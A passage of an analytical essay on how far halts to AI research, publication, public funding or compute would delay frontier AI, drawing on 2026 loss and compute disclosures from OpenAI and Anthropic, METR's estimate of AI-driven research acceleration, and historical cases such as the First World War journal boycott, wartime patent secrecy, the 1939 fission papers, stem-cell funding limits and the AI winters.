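In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests a mundane explanation for the bend. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026, just when the loss began to drop, it finished a model code-named Spud, which company president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and then used its accumulated compute for a few larger runs. The timing fits, because five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months. gw doesn't claim to know this happened, but calls it the null hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out.

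Anthropic's loss record, which Kaplan published on 4 December in reply to OpenAI, gives this reading some support. 机器之心 reports a loss of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.225 for the best internal model in November. The loss therefore fell by about 0.020 a year up to April 2026 and 0.043 a year since, so the rate roughly doubled. But this evidence depends on unreleased models, since the best released one, Claude Fable 5.2, has a loss of 0.237.

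The two companies measured their losses separately, so only the percentage changes can be compared, and only roughly. From mid-2024 to November 2026, OpenAI's loss fell by 19.0% (GPT-4o to the unreleased model) and Anthropic's by 19.4% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the internal model). OpenAI made nearly all of its improvement at the end, while Anthropic had made about half by April. OpenAI falling behind in pretraining and then catching up would produce this pattern. The similar totals could also be a coincidence, since the test sets differ.

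If gw is right, the episode resembles a small trial of a halt. One line of work at a leading company stalled for two years, and the company then made up most of the lost progress in less than one. It had access to every published paper during the stall, so papers alone evidently weren't enough to prevent the stall. Meanwhile, its models kept improving through reinforcement learning.

### Equal loss, unequal capability

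Kaplan objects to using loss as a yardstick for limits on AI mainly because it misses this second route. The table shows pretraining losses and AECI scores as reported by 机器之心. AECI is Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index. Losses can only be compared between models from the same company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
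| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. OpenAI built GPT-4.5 mainly by scaling up pretraining, while o3 got far more reinforcement learning. Anthropic's three Sonnet models have the same loss to three decimal places, yet the last scores 10.5 points above the first.

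OpenAI developed o1 and o3 without publishing the algorithm behind them. A publication halt would therefore not have affected the work that produced OpenAI's largest gain between 2023 and 2025, although that work used reinforcement learning, a general idea that has been public for decades.

### Frontier models below 10²⁶ FLOP

On the day Kaplan's article appeared, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that people overestimate the compute behind Claude. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, reports a clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

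Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the compute used for frontier models, replied to backslashN that the word "most" makes the statement consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. Nesov, an outsider, guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that methods which became available later in 2026 make pretraining about three times as efficient. If both guesses are right, a developer using those methods could match Fable 5 with about 10²⁶ FLOP.

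IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish attributes a large part of the recent gains to better algorithms, not just more compute. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a training run. He adds that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, artificial data and reinforcement learning use so much of it.

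If an H100 chip costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its capacity, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million. That is less than 2% of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Much of the rest goes on serving customers, but the company can still afford many experiments for every model it releases. Only a very strict cap on the size of single training runs would restrict those experiments.

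The statement doesn't show how fast Anthropic's training runs have grown, because the company hasn't given figures for earlier years. Anthropic also believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so the same may not hold for OpenAI or Google. And the disclosure helps Anthropic's case that regulators should stop relying on a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, though the lower threshold it prefers would cover more of its own models.

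### How much of the research AI now does

Part of the improvement in methods now comes from the models themselves. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, because Claude writes much of it while the engineer directs and reviews. Code per engineer had been constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

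Staff estimates are hardly better, because people are poor judges of their own productivity gains. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at around fourfold. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey, in which Anthropic asked whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research, and concluded that the answers provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the questions were poorly framed, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had also found that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

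Tests of the models avoid that problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models could complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Results on actual research problems are more modest. On the nanoGPT speedrun, each further 1% cut in training time costs very roughly $2,500 of human labour. AI agents working alone gave better value than people for at most the first $3,000 of spending, and some found no real improvement. The best agents ran on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since overtaken. The test didn't cover people and AI working together.

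The relevant measure for a halt is how much faster a whole company improves its models. The most direct attempt to measure this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw internal data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, training compute and the scores of unreleased models. They compared the growth of AECI scores since October 2025 with the growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

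Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast in the later period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If so, AI accounts for nearly 40% of Anthropic's current pace, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, out of a total of 1.9.

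In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Other explanations for the speed-up

The estimate of 1.9 could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of analysis, and including models from all developers lowers it to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

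Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that from public models alone one could argue for a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but that unreleased internal models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a compromise also fits quite well, with a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. A jump could come from training a much larger model, so a jump alone wouldn't show that research had sped up.

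The blogger nostalgebraist raises a more serious objection in a comment on METR's findings, posted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread that began that year. nostalgebraist points out that the frontier had already sped up about twofold in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that this speed-up came entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when they sped up by about the same factor. Nobody credits AI assistance for OpenAI's speed-up, and Anthropic's may just be the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later.

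METR agrees that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but Anthropic redacted the details. Nostalgebraist's explanation is hard to dismiss on the public evidence. DeepSeek published a working recipe for reasoning models in January 2025. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic had that recipe for most of a year before its own trend changed, so reading about the method can't have been the difficult part.

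Tom Davidson of Forethought largely accepts METR's findings. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he argues that they count against the extreme view that extra research labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. They don't test the more moderate view, which he finds more plausible, that a shortage of compute would keep progress from accelerating beyond several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

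### Which halts this weakens and which it strengthens

None of the recent gains at OpenAI and Anthropic obviously depended on public money. Private revenue and investment pay for the experiments, the artificial data and the AI models that now do part of the work. As the companies do more of their own research, outside research becomes a smaller share of what they can use. In the earlier example with invented spillovers, the leader did three of the field's five units of research, and a publication halt delayed it by three weeks. If AI help doubles the leader's own research to six units and nothing else changes, the delay falls to under two weeks.

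The leading laboratories also already withhold much of what others could learn from them. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details might help competitors speed up their own work. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss record, but similarly noted that it gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Both companies evidently believe that rivals could use what they know. A ban on publishing it would mostly require them to do what they already do.

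A full research halt looks more effective than before, because it would stop the part of the work that has sped up. With methods improving threefold a year and training compute growing 4.1-fold, a two-year halt to all progress in methods meant a delay of ten and a half months. If capability advances 1.9 times as fast while compute grows at the same rate, and AECI scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, then methods must be improving almost 30-fold a year. The same halt would then cause a delay of about 17 months. METR's range for the speed-up in capability, 1.1 to 2.9, gives delays of 12 to 19 months.

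These figures are too high if nostalgebraist is right that the speed-up came from a single change in training, since the gains from that change will eventually run out. They also include, as progress in methods, every gain that didn't come from more training compute, such as gains from better data and longer reinforcement learning. A halt that let companies keep collecting data and training with known methods would therefore remove less progress than the figures include.

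A halt inside companies would have to cover AI agents as well as people. If researchers stopped work but agents could go on proposing and running experiments, the companies would lose only the human share of their research, which is shrinking. But agents need chips to run and to test their ideas, so a compute cap that covered experiments would restrict them too. Research would probably recover faster than after past interruptions, because a company can restart its agents in a day, whereas human researchers find other jobs during a long halt.

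### The public ideas inside private models

Private research is less self-sufficient than secrecy about recent work can make it look. OpenAI and Anthropic build on the transformer and decades of other published research. The AI models they use for research depend on it even more directly than their human researchers do, because a model learns most of what it knows about machine learning from the papers and code in its training text. If nobody had published anything since 2017, neither company could work as it does today.

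It is much harder to tell how much new additions to that literature help the leaders. Chinese developers, universities and independent researchers still publish methods such as Muon, and an American company can adopt one without telling anybody. AI agents might make new papers more useful, since they can read everything that appears and test the promising ideas cheaply. In that case, a publication halt would slow the leaders more than one would expect from how little they publish themselves.

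The disclosures are also selective. OpenAI chose the test set and published losses without the training compute. Anthropic gave an upper limit for most of its models without saying which ones, and decided what METR could publish. Both companies released their figures while arguing for limits on the pace of AI, and evidence of rapid progress strengthens that argument. According to 机器之心, people have called on Google to publish its losses as well. Google is relevant because it has more of its own published research to draw on than OpenAI or Anthropic. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed which methods behind its 2026 models began in someone else's paper.

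## Past cuts in research funding and publication

Outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI and Anthropic would lose if other researchers stopped publishing. The loss is easier to measure in older sciences, where wars, laws and worried scientists have at times cut off funding or publication.

Economists usually estimate the effect of a halt by comparing the research it affected with similar research it didn't. Suppose American work in a restricted field doubles over several years, while American work in a similar, unrestricted field triples. The restricted field would presumably have tripled too, so the restriction left its output a third lower than it would have been. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both fields equally, such as a recession. It works only if the two fields would have grown at the same rate without the restriction.

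### Losing the best foreign papers

The First World War split the world's scientists into two camps, Germany and Austria-Hungary on one side and Britain, France and later the United States on the other. Afterward, scientists in the Allied countries boycotted their German colleagues until June 1926. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, used this break to measure how much scientists depend on reading one another's work.

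The First World War delayed the exchange of journals between enemy countries. Date stamps at Harvard's library show that a leading German chemistry journal arrived 26 days after publication before the war, about 500 days after in 1917, and still about 100 days after in the early 1920s. The delay for the main French journal rose only from 21 days to 45. Scientists also met less often. They held 443 large international congresses from 1900 to 1914 but only seven from 1915 to 1918, and every such congress in 1919 excluded Germans. The share of citations going to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85%. Citations of enemy papers from before the war didn't fall, so scientists were probably unaware of the new work rather than refusing to cite it.

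To measure the effect on output, Iaria and colleagues followed 8,734 scientists who had university posts by 1914 and counted their papers in 160 leading journals from 1905 to 1930. They ranked each combination of field and country by how much it had relied on the enemy camp's best research before the war. American biochemists relied heavily on German work, and 32% of their citations to top research went to the enemy camp. The share was 6% for American biologists, who mostly used American and British work. Both groups lived through the same war in the same country, so any gap in output that opened between them after 1914 probably came from losing access to German papers.

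After 1914, the biochemists published 33% fewer papers a year than expected from the biologists' record. The estimate is imprecise, and its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 57%. But it barely changed when Iaria and colleagues left out chemists, some of whom were developing poison gas, or controlled for each country's war deaths.

Most of the damage came from losing access to a small number of papers. Scientists who relied on the enemy camp's top 1% of papers, ranked by later citations, lost more than twice as much output as those who relied to the same degree on its top 3%. The effect on the most important work was larger still. Before the war, a scientist in a field like American biochemistry had about a one in a thousand chance each year of writing a paper that led to a Nobel nomination. The estimated fall was about as large, which would have eliminated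 that chance.

This was a partial publication halt, since each camp went on publishing for itself, and it lasted 12 years. By 1927 German journals were reaching Harvard almost as fast as before the war, but in 1930 the relative output of the scientists who had depended on them still hadn't recovered. Everyone in the sample had already held a post in 1914, so by 1930 they may have been too far into their careers to catch up with work they had missed.

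The comparison can't measure how much science as a whole slowed down. The total loss was larger than the gap between the groups if the biologists also suffered, and smaller if editors filled the space biochemists left with other people's papers.

### More access to engineered mice

Access can also improve suddenly. Biologists study disease in mice with altered genes, and in the 1990s the chemical company DuPont held the rights to some of the most useful kinds and set conditions on academics who wanted to use them. In the late 1990s the National Institutes of Health signed agreements that relaxed these conditions for certain mice but not others. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) linked both groups of mice to the papers that had introduced them and compared the research that followed.

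Follow-on research increased for the mice that the agreements covered. Murray and colleagues traced most of this increase to people exploring a wider range of questions, and new researchers entered the field. Scientists didn't create fewer new mice, so greater openness apparently didn't weaken the incentive to do original work, as Bostrom had suggested it might. However, academics work for reputation more than for sales.

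The papers about these mice had been public all along, and the agreements changed only who could use the animals and how. The nearest equivalent in AI is the release of code and model weights, which a publication halt would also stop. If the mouse result also holds in reverse, such a halt would reduce the number of newcomers and the variety of what they try. That would affect the frontier slowly, mainly through the loss of unusual ideas that the large companies wouldn't have tried themselves. However, stopping access might not fully reverse the effects of allowing it, because people who have already learned to use a tool don't forget how.

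### Patents under secrecy orders

During the Second World War, the US Patent Office could order an inventor to keep a patent application secret. The inventor had to wait for the patent and couldn't disclose the invention without permission, which often made it impossible to sell. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) used archival records to identify about three quarters of the roughly 11,200 orders, which covered inventions from radar and cryptography to synthetic rubber. The office issued orders on about one in 25 applications, then lifted nearly all the orders at once in November 1945.

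Gross couldn't simply compare secret patents with open ones, because officials had picked the more important inventions to keep secret. But because of the mass release, the length of secrecy depended on the filing date. An application filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one filed in mid-1945 stayed secret for a few months. Gross therefore looked at how the gap in later citations between secret and open patents of the same type and year changed with the length of secrecy. By this measure, secret patents from 1945 received about 1.65 times as many citations as those from 1940. Patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open showed no such pattern, which makes it more likely that secrecy caused the difference.

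Most of the missing citations would have come from patents filed three or four years after the original. The difference fades among later patents. Inventors therefore seem to have missed a round of follow-on work, then built on the ideas once they could read about them. DuPont's product catalogues fit this account. Hardly any of the new chemical terms from secret patents appear in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 the difference between secret and other patents had disappeared.

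The effect on companies lasted longer. Those with a high share of secret applications were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the difference persisted until at least 1960. It came mostly from small companies and from companies without a contract for war research. Gross found no detectable loss of follow-on inventions among government contractors, which could ask permission to share a secret with suppliers and had a buyer for the result.

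A secrecy order worked like a publication halt for a single invention, but it was much harsher because it also delayed the patent and could block sales. AI companies under a publication halt would still have paying customers, so they would have little reason to abandon their field as the small patent holders did.

### The fission papers

Physicists have also tried to keep research secret without being ordered to. In early 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, feared that splitting uranium atoms might release enough neutrons to split more of them, which would make an enormously powerful bomb possible. He wanted everyone outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) recounts that Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, at first dismissed the idea.

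In March 1939 teams at Columbia and in Paris independently found that fission releases neutrons. Szilard's group then came close to an agreement to delay publication. Columbia asked a journal to hold its papers, a laboratory in Washington promised to cooperate, and leading British physicists supported the plan. Niels Bohr went along despite doubting it would work. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. They didn't believe every laboratory would keep to such a pact, and they worried about losing credit and funding. They had also seen a news release that wrongly credited an American laboratory with their discovery. The US government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, instead attributes the refusal to a letter that one American group had sent to a journal before joining the plan. The attempt collapsed in about three weeks.

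On 22 April Joliot's team published an estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany soon wrote to their governments, and both countries then began official research programmes. Weart thinks the French paper may also have prompted early letters to the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

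A second attempt succeeded in 1940, as German troops were defeating France. The American physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of physicists, who decided what to hold back. By then Szilard had already convinced colleagues to withhold two crucial results. One was that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. The other was a prediction that a reactor could produce a new element, later named plutonium, that would also undergo fission. But in June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards plutonium, because they hadn't seen its connection with fission.

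The carbon result may have mattered most for Germany. German physicists measured carbon and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, so they turned to heavy water and never obtained enough of it. Soviet, French and British researchers also neglected carbon at first. Weart suggests that publishing the American measurement could conceivably have changed the course of the war. This may overstate the effect of secrecy, because Wilhelm Hanle, another German physicist, soon pointed out that impurities in the carbon could explain the bad result. Germany also spent far less on its nuclear project than the United States did.

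The secrecy partly backfired in the Soviet Union. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flerov, then an army lieutenant, noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. Spies had been reporting the same thing since 1941. According to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb geographies*, these reports changed the Soviet leadership's view that such a weapon was a distant prospect. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the Americans, using roughly the American design.

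Without a comparison group, nobody can say how many years the delay lasted. The second attempt, a publication halt, kept American fission research out of the journals for the rest of the war. It may have helped keep Germany on the wrong material until its project ended. It didn't stop the Soviet Union from learning that a bomb was possible or from getting much of the method by other means.

### Stem cells without federal money

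Human embryonic stem cells can grow into any tissue of the body, but scientists destroy an embryo to extract them. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush barred federal money for research on any such cells extracted after that date. American scientists could still do the work with private money, but The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* reports that they had to raise the funds and set up a separate laboratory with its own staff, equipment and supplies. The rule lasted until March 2009. It was a small-scale halt in public funding, since one government stopped paying for most of one field and left everyone else free to continue.

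*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) tracked all the later papers, in the United States and abroad, that cited the field's core papers up to 2001. It did the same for the founding papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off that was discovered at about the same time but wasn't subject to the rule. This comparison accounted for the general spread of science to other countries, which would have reduced America's share anyway.

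By this measure, American research on embryonic stem cells fell 35 to 40% below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and output recovered between 2004 and 2007 while the rule was still in force. Researchers at elite universities recovered almost completely, which Furman and colleagues attribute to funding from other sources. Researchers at other American universities didn't recover in the same way. Work with foreign partners suffered less than work by Americans alone.

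A shortfall of that size from August 2001 to the end of 2003 equals about 11 months of American work. The United States produced about a third of the field's papers, so the field as a whole would have lost less than four months of work if other countries had carried on as before. The actual loss was probably smaller, because some other countries saw an opportunity and expanded their research.

*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015), by contrast, counted 1,847 papers on embryonic stem cells and found no significant overall effect on American research. The table shows each group's share of the papers in that field and in two others, from the late 1990s to 2010.

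| Where the researchers worked | Embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| 34 countries with permissive rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| 10 countries with restrictive rules | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Vakili and colleagues also found an early lag, but scientists had published only 42 papers on embryonic stem cells in the five years after the first major one in 1998, so a total up to 2010 consists mostly of papers from the recovery. Furman and colleagues tracked the years just after the rule. A cut can do real damage for two or three years but barely affect a ten-year total.

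Much of the replacement money came from American states. Five of them, including California and Massachusetts, began funding the research in 2005 or 2006, and in 2007 the states together provided $250 million. From about 2007, publications rose steeply in the states that had started early and fell in those that provided no funding. California eventually produced 30% of American publications in the field. Researchers also turned to foreign collaborators, who co-authored almost 30% of American papers on embryonic stem cells and came disproportionately from countries with permissive rules.

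The bottom row of the table covers Germany, France, Japan and seven other countries that restricted embryonic stem-cell research itself rather than one source of its funding. This is closer to a full research halt, although only within those countries. Their share of embryonic stem-cell papers was about 60% lower than their share of other stem-cell papers, and the gap still existed in 2010. Public opposition may have caused part of the gap even without a law. Still, restricting the research evidently had a much larger and longer-lasting effect than withdrawing one source of funding.

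The American rule also did more damage to the work it targeted. Vakili and colleagues cite a 2014 study that found that the American share of research on extracting new cell lines fell by about 6% relative to the country's other embryonic stem-cell work. Research on extracting new lines made up less than a tenth of the field, so the loss hardly affected the total.

### Two AI winters

AI research has lost much of its public money twice. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that AI had not delivered what its researchers had promised. Methods that solved toy problems failed on realistic ones, because the number of possibilities grew too fast. Britain cut its funding sharply, and substantial AI research survived at only a few universities. American military funders became stricter at about the same time. Large-scale British funding returned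 ten years later, when the government launched the Alvey computing programme to keep up with Japan.

Some important work continued in between. Researchers at Edinburgh developed an efficient version of Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Geoffrey Hinton finished a doctorate on neural networks there and later moved to California. In 1986 he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed how to train networks with several layers using backpropagation, which developers still use to calculate how each parameter should change.

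The second winter began around 1987 and lasted into the 1990s. Companies had spent heavily on expert systems (programs built from hand-written rules) and on special computers to run them. The market collapsed because the systems proved expensive to maintain and ordinary computers came to match the special ones. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, cut its AI spending around the same time. Both winters resemble a public-funding halt, but in the second, companies also withdrew. That could happen again, given how far AI shares fell in the autumn of 2026.

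Even so, several ideas behind later AI systems date from the second winter or soon after. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, trained a convolutional network to read handwritten digits. IBM researchers began translating text with statistics instead of grammar rules. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM in 1997. Companies paid for the first two projects, and the LSTM came from universities and institutes in Germany and Switzerland.

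It is very hard to estimate how much the winters delayed AI, because no similar field kept its funding and could serve as a comparison. Funders also cut AI because its progress had disappointed them, so slow progress afterwards may have had the same causes as the cuts. One such cause was hardware. The Bell Labs network had only about 10,000 parameters, and neural networks didn't clearly outperform rival methods until computers had become thousands of times faster. More grants in 1990 would have produced more researchers and papers, but chips like those of 2012 wouldn't have arrived much sooner.

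### What carries over to frontier AI

The biochemists of 1914 and the stem-cell researchers of 2001 relied mostly on public or university money and published to build their reputations. Frontier AI instead depends on private investors, and a few large companies do most of the work and sell the results.

The stem-cell finding applies even more strongly to frontier AI because of this difference. American output took several years to recover because states had to create new programmes and universities had to find donors. If governments stopped paying for AI capability research, the companies that already pay for nearly all frontier work would have no lost funding to replace. Recovery would probably be uneven in AI too. Well-known groups could get company money, as elite stem-cell groups found donors, while less prominent universities would lose staff and students. Frontier developers would then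 lose any cheap methods those universities would have invented.

The wartime loss of journals is harder to apply to AI, because the cut-off biochemists had no other good source of German results. If, as a pessimistic case, a publication halt reduced every AI company's research output by the same 33%, the long-run delay would be slightly under two months at the growth rates used earlier. The ends of the confidence interval, 9% and 57%, give delays of about two weeks and nearly four months. Science grew far more slowly in the 1920s, so the same percentage loss would have taken years to make up.

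This calculation treats all research as equally useful, and the wartime evidence suggests it isn't. The finding that the top 1% of papers mattered most doesn't depend on who pays for the research, so there is good reason to expect the same in AI. It also fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that one architecture accounted for most of a decade's gain in efficiency. Losing access to one paper like the one that introduced the transformer could delay a company by a year or two, until its own researchers or someone it hired found the idea, while losing access to a thousand ordinary papers might delay it by a few weeks.

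However, some of that loss has already happened. The leading companies hold back their best methods, which leaves each of them in roughly the position of the American biochemists in 1917, and their models have kept improving quickly. A formal halt would end the publishing that remains, mostly by universities and Chinese developers.

The evidence on who would lose most is mixed. In the First World War, the most productive scientists lost 5 to 15 times as much output as the rest in absolute terms, though people who publish little also have little to lose. Under the secrecy orders, large firms and government contractors were the least affected. OpenAI and Google resemble the contractors more closely, because they have large research staffs, can share results freely inside the company, and have customers for what they make. A small developer that relies on other people's papers is more like the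 biochemists.

The fission case most resembles frontier AI because only a few groups could do the decisive experiments. One group's refusal was enough to end the 1939 agreement, and an AI publication halt would have the same weakness as long as a capable developer such as DeepSeek did not join. The Soviet experience applies even more strongly to AI, because Flerov had to guess from missing articles that a bomb was possible, whereas AI companies announce each new ability and sell access to it.

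A mistake like Germany's with carbon seems less likely now, because an AI company can test many approaches cheaply and doesn't have to base its programme on one difficult measurement. But if gw's account of OpenAI's pretraining is right, a mistake held back even one of the richest developers for about two years.

None of these episodes stopped a whole field everywhere, so they give little guidance on the effects of a full, worldwide halt to research. The 60% shortfall in stem-cell papers from restrictive countries suggests that researchers mostly obey such rules, but other countries were free to take over the work.

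The AI winters offer a rough parallel to a compute cap. Slow chips limited neural networks for decades, but researchers still invented convolutional networks and the LSTM, partly on very small budgets. Neither method reached its full value at the time, but both soon became standard for recognising images and speech once faster chips arrived, because the ideas had already been published.

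## How companies, governments and researchers would respond to a halt

The US restriction on federal funding for stem-cell research lost much of its effect once states and private donors replaced the money. Companies, governments and researchers would also respond to a halt in AI research, and critics expect their responses to cancel most of the delay. Whether the critics are right depends heavily on what the halt forbids.

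### Outlawing the search for better methods

The strictest proposal comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, an institute that wants governments to prevent superintelligence. On If Anyone Builds It, their book's website, they call for a ban on both research into more efficient AI methods and its publication. Governments can watch large data centres, but if a new algorithm let people train powerful AI on consumer hardware, governments would have to police ordinary computers, and enforcement would be harsher and fail sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how many breakthroughs remain before AI can build smarter AI by itself, but it could be one or five.

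They accept that no law can stop people from thinking, and that some researchers might share results through an underground network. But they expect a ban on publishing to deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people" and nearly all corporations. They expect police and intelligence agencies to pursue the rest as seriously as they would someone enriching uranium in a garage.

The 99.9% figure is a guess, and a cut that large would still leave about 258 papers circulating each year, based on the roughly 258,000 AI papers published in 2024. The transformer was introduced in a single paper, and the experiments behind it were cheap enough for a small group to run in secret. However, an underground group could hardly turn such an idea into a frontier model, because the computing for the final training run alone can cost over $100 million. The claim about corporations therefore matters more. It is also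 easier to believe, because only a few companies can train frontier models and they need to sell the results openly.

Even if everyone complied with a halt, progress would continue as long as compute kept growing. Yudkowsky and Soares consider better hardware just as dangerous as better algorithms, and MIRI's draft treaty would cap training runs as well as ban research.

Steven Byrnes, whose breakdown of progress in methods came up earlier, also wants less publication, but for a different reason. He doubts that large language models will ever lead to AI that transforms the world, and thinks that will take a new kind of algorithm. He argued in 2023 that a pause in giant training runs could therefore backfire, because researchers who couldn't scale up would spend more time looking for new ideas. He thought it most important to keep such ideas, and the software for using them, out of public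 view, so he asked researchers not to publish them and managers not to hire or promote people for their papers. He didn't expect this to delay such AI by much.

Byrnes thinks important ideas can go unnoticed for a long time. His example is belief propagation, a method for updating many related probabilities at once. Judea Pearl published it in 1982, although 1960s computers could have run it. One reader replied that the method would have had few uses earlier. AI research today has far more people and money than Pearl's field had, so a 20-year gap seems less likely, at least for ideas close to what researchers are already working on.

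Another objection to Byrnes is that pausing language models could slow the search for a new paradigm, because better models help people do research of every kind, including research on whatever might replace them. This objection has become stronger since 2023. Byrnes put AI assistants in the same class as other programming tools, but they have become much more than that if METR is right that AI now accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

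### The dispute over "AI 2040: Plan A"

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters published in July 2026, takes nearly the opposite approach to publication. In the scenario, the United States, China and other countries regulate what companies may do with giant clusters of chips, and all AI research is open to inspection. The governments try to slow the discovery of better methods and get most improvement from larger training runs instead. Where methods do improve, regulators favour improvements that are hard to copy, such as huge collections of reinforcement learning tasks.

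Openness is also meant to weaken the race, because a company that can't keep a discovery to itself can't make much money from it and so has less reason to look for one. A critic of the scenario replied that researchers have freely given away most of the important advances, including the transformer. That is a fair objection, because Google was publishing nearly everything when it invented the transformer, and the prospect of sharing evidently didn't remove its incentive.

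The critic wanted legal penalties for passing on new AI knowledge. Only researchers with security clearances would have access to advanced work. Chinese officials and researchers would be constantly present in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones. Without such rules, the critic expected somebody to publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make controls on data centres useless.

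Another participant in the discussion thought a small laboratory was unlikely to do this, because about 90% of progress in methods depends on compute. The figure fits the findings of Gundlach and colleagues. But their result comes mostly from two discoveries, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. Two cases are little evidence about the next discovery, and even the transformer already helped in very small models. The disagreement is about how likely an exceptionally efficient algorithm is, and past rates of progress can't settle that.

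If two governments kept such an algorithm to themselves, either could run it secretly, and neither could be sure that the other hadn't. The critic granted that this would still be very bad news, and hoped only that secrecy would postpone it.

A publication halt also favours whoever is already ahead if it lets them continue their own research. Plan A avoids this by opening up everyone's research, and Yudkowsky and Soares avoid it by stopping everyone's.

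### Money and people that go elsewhere

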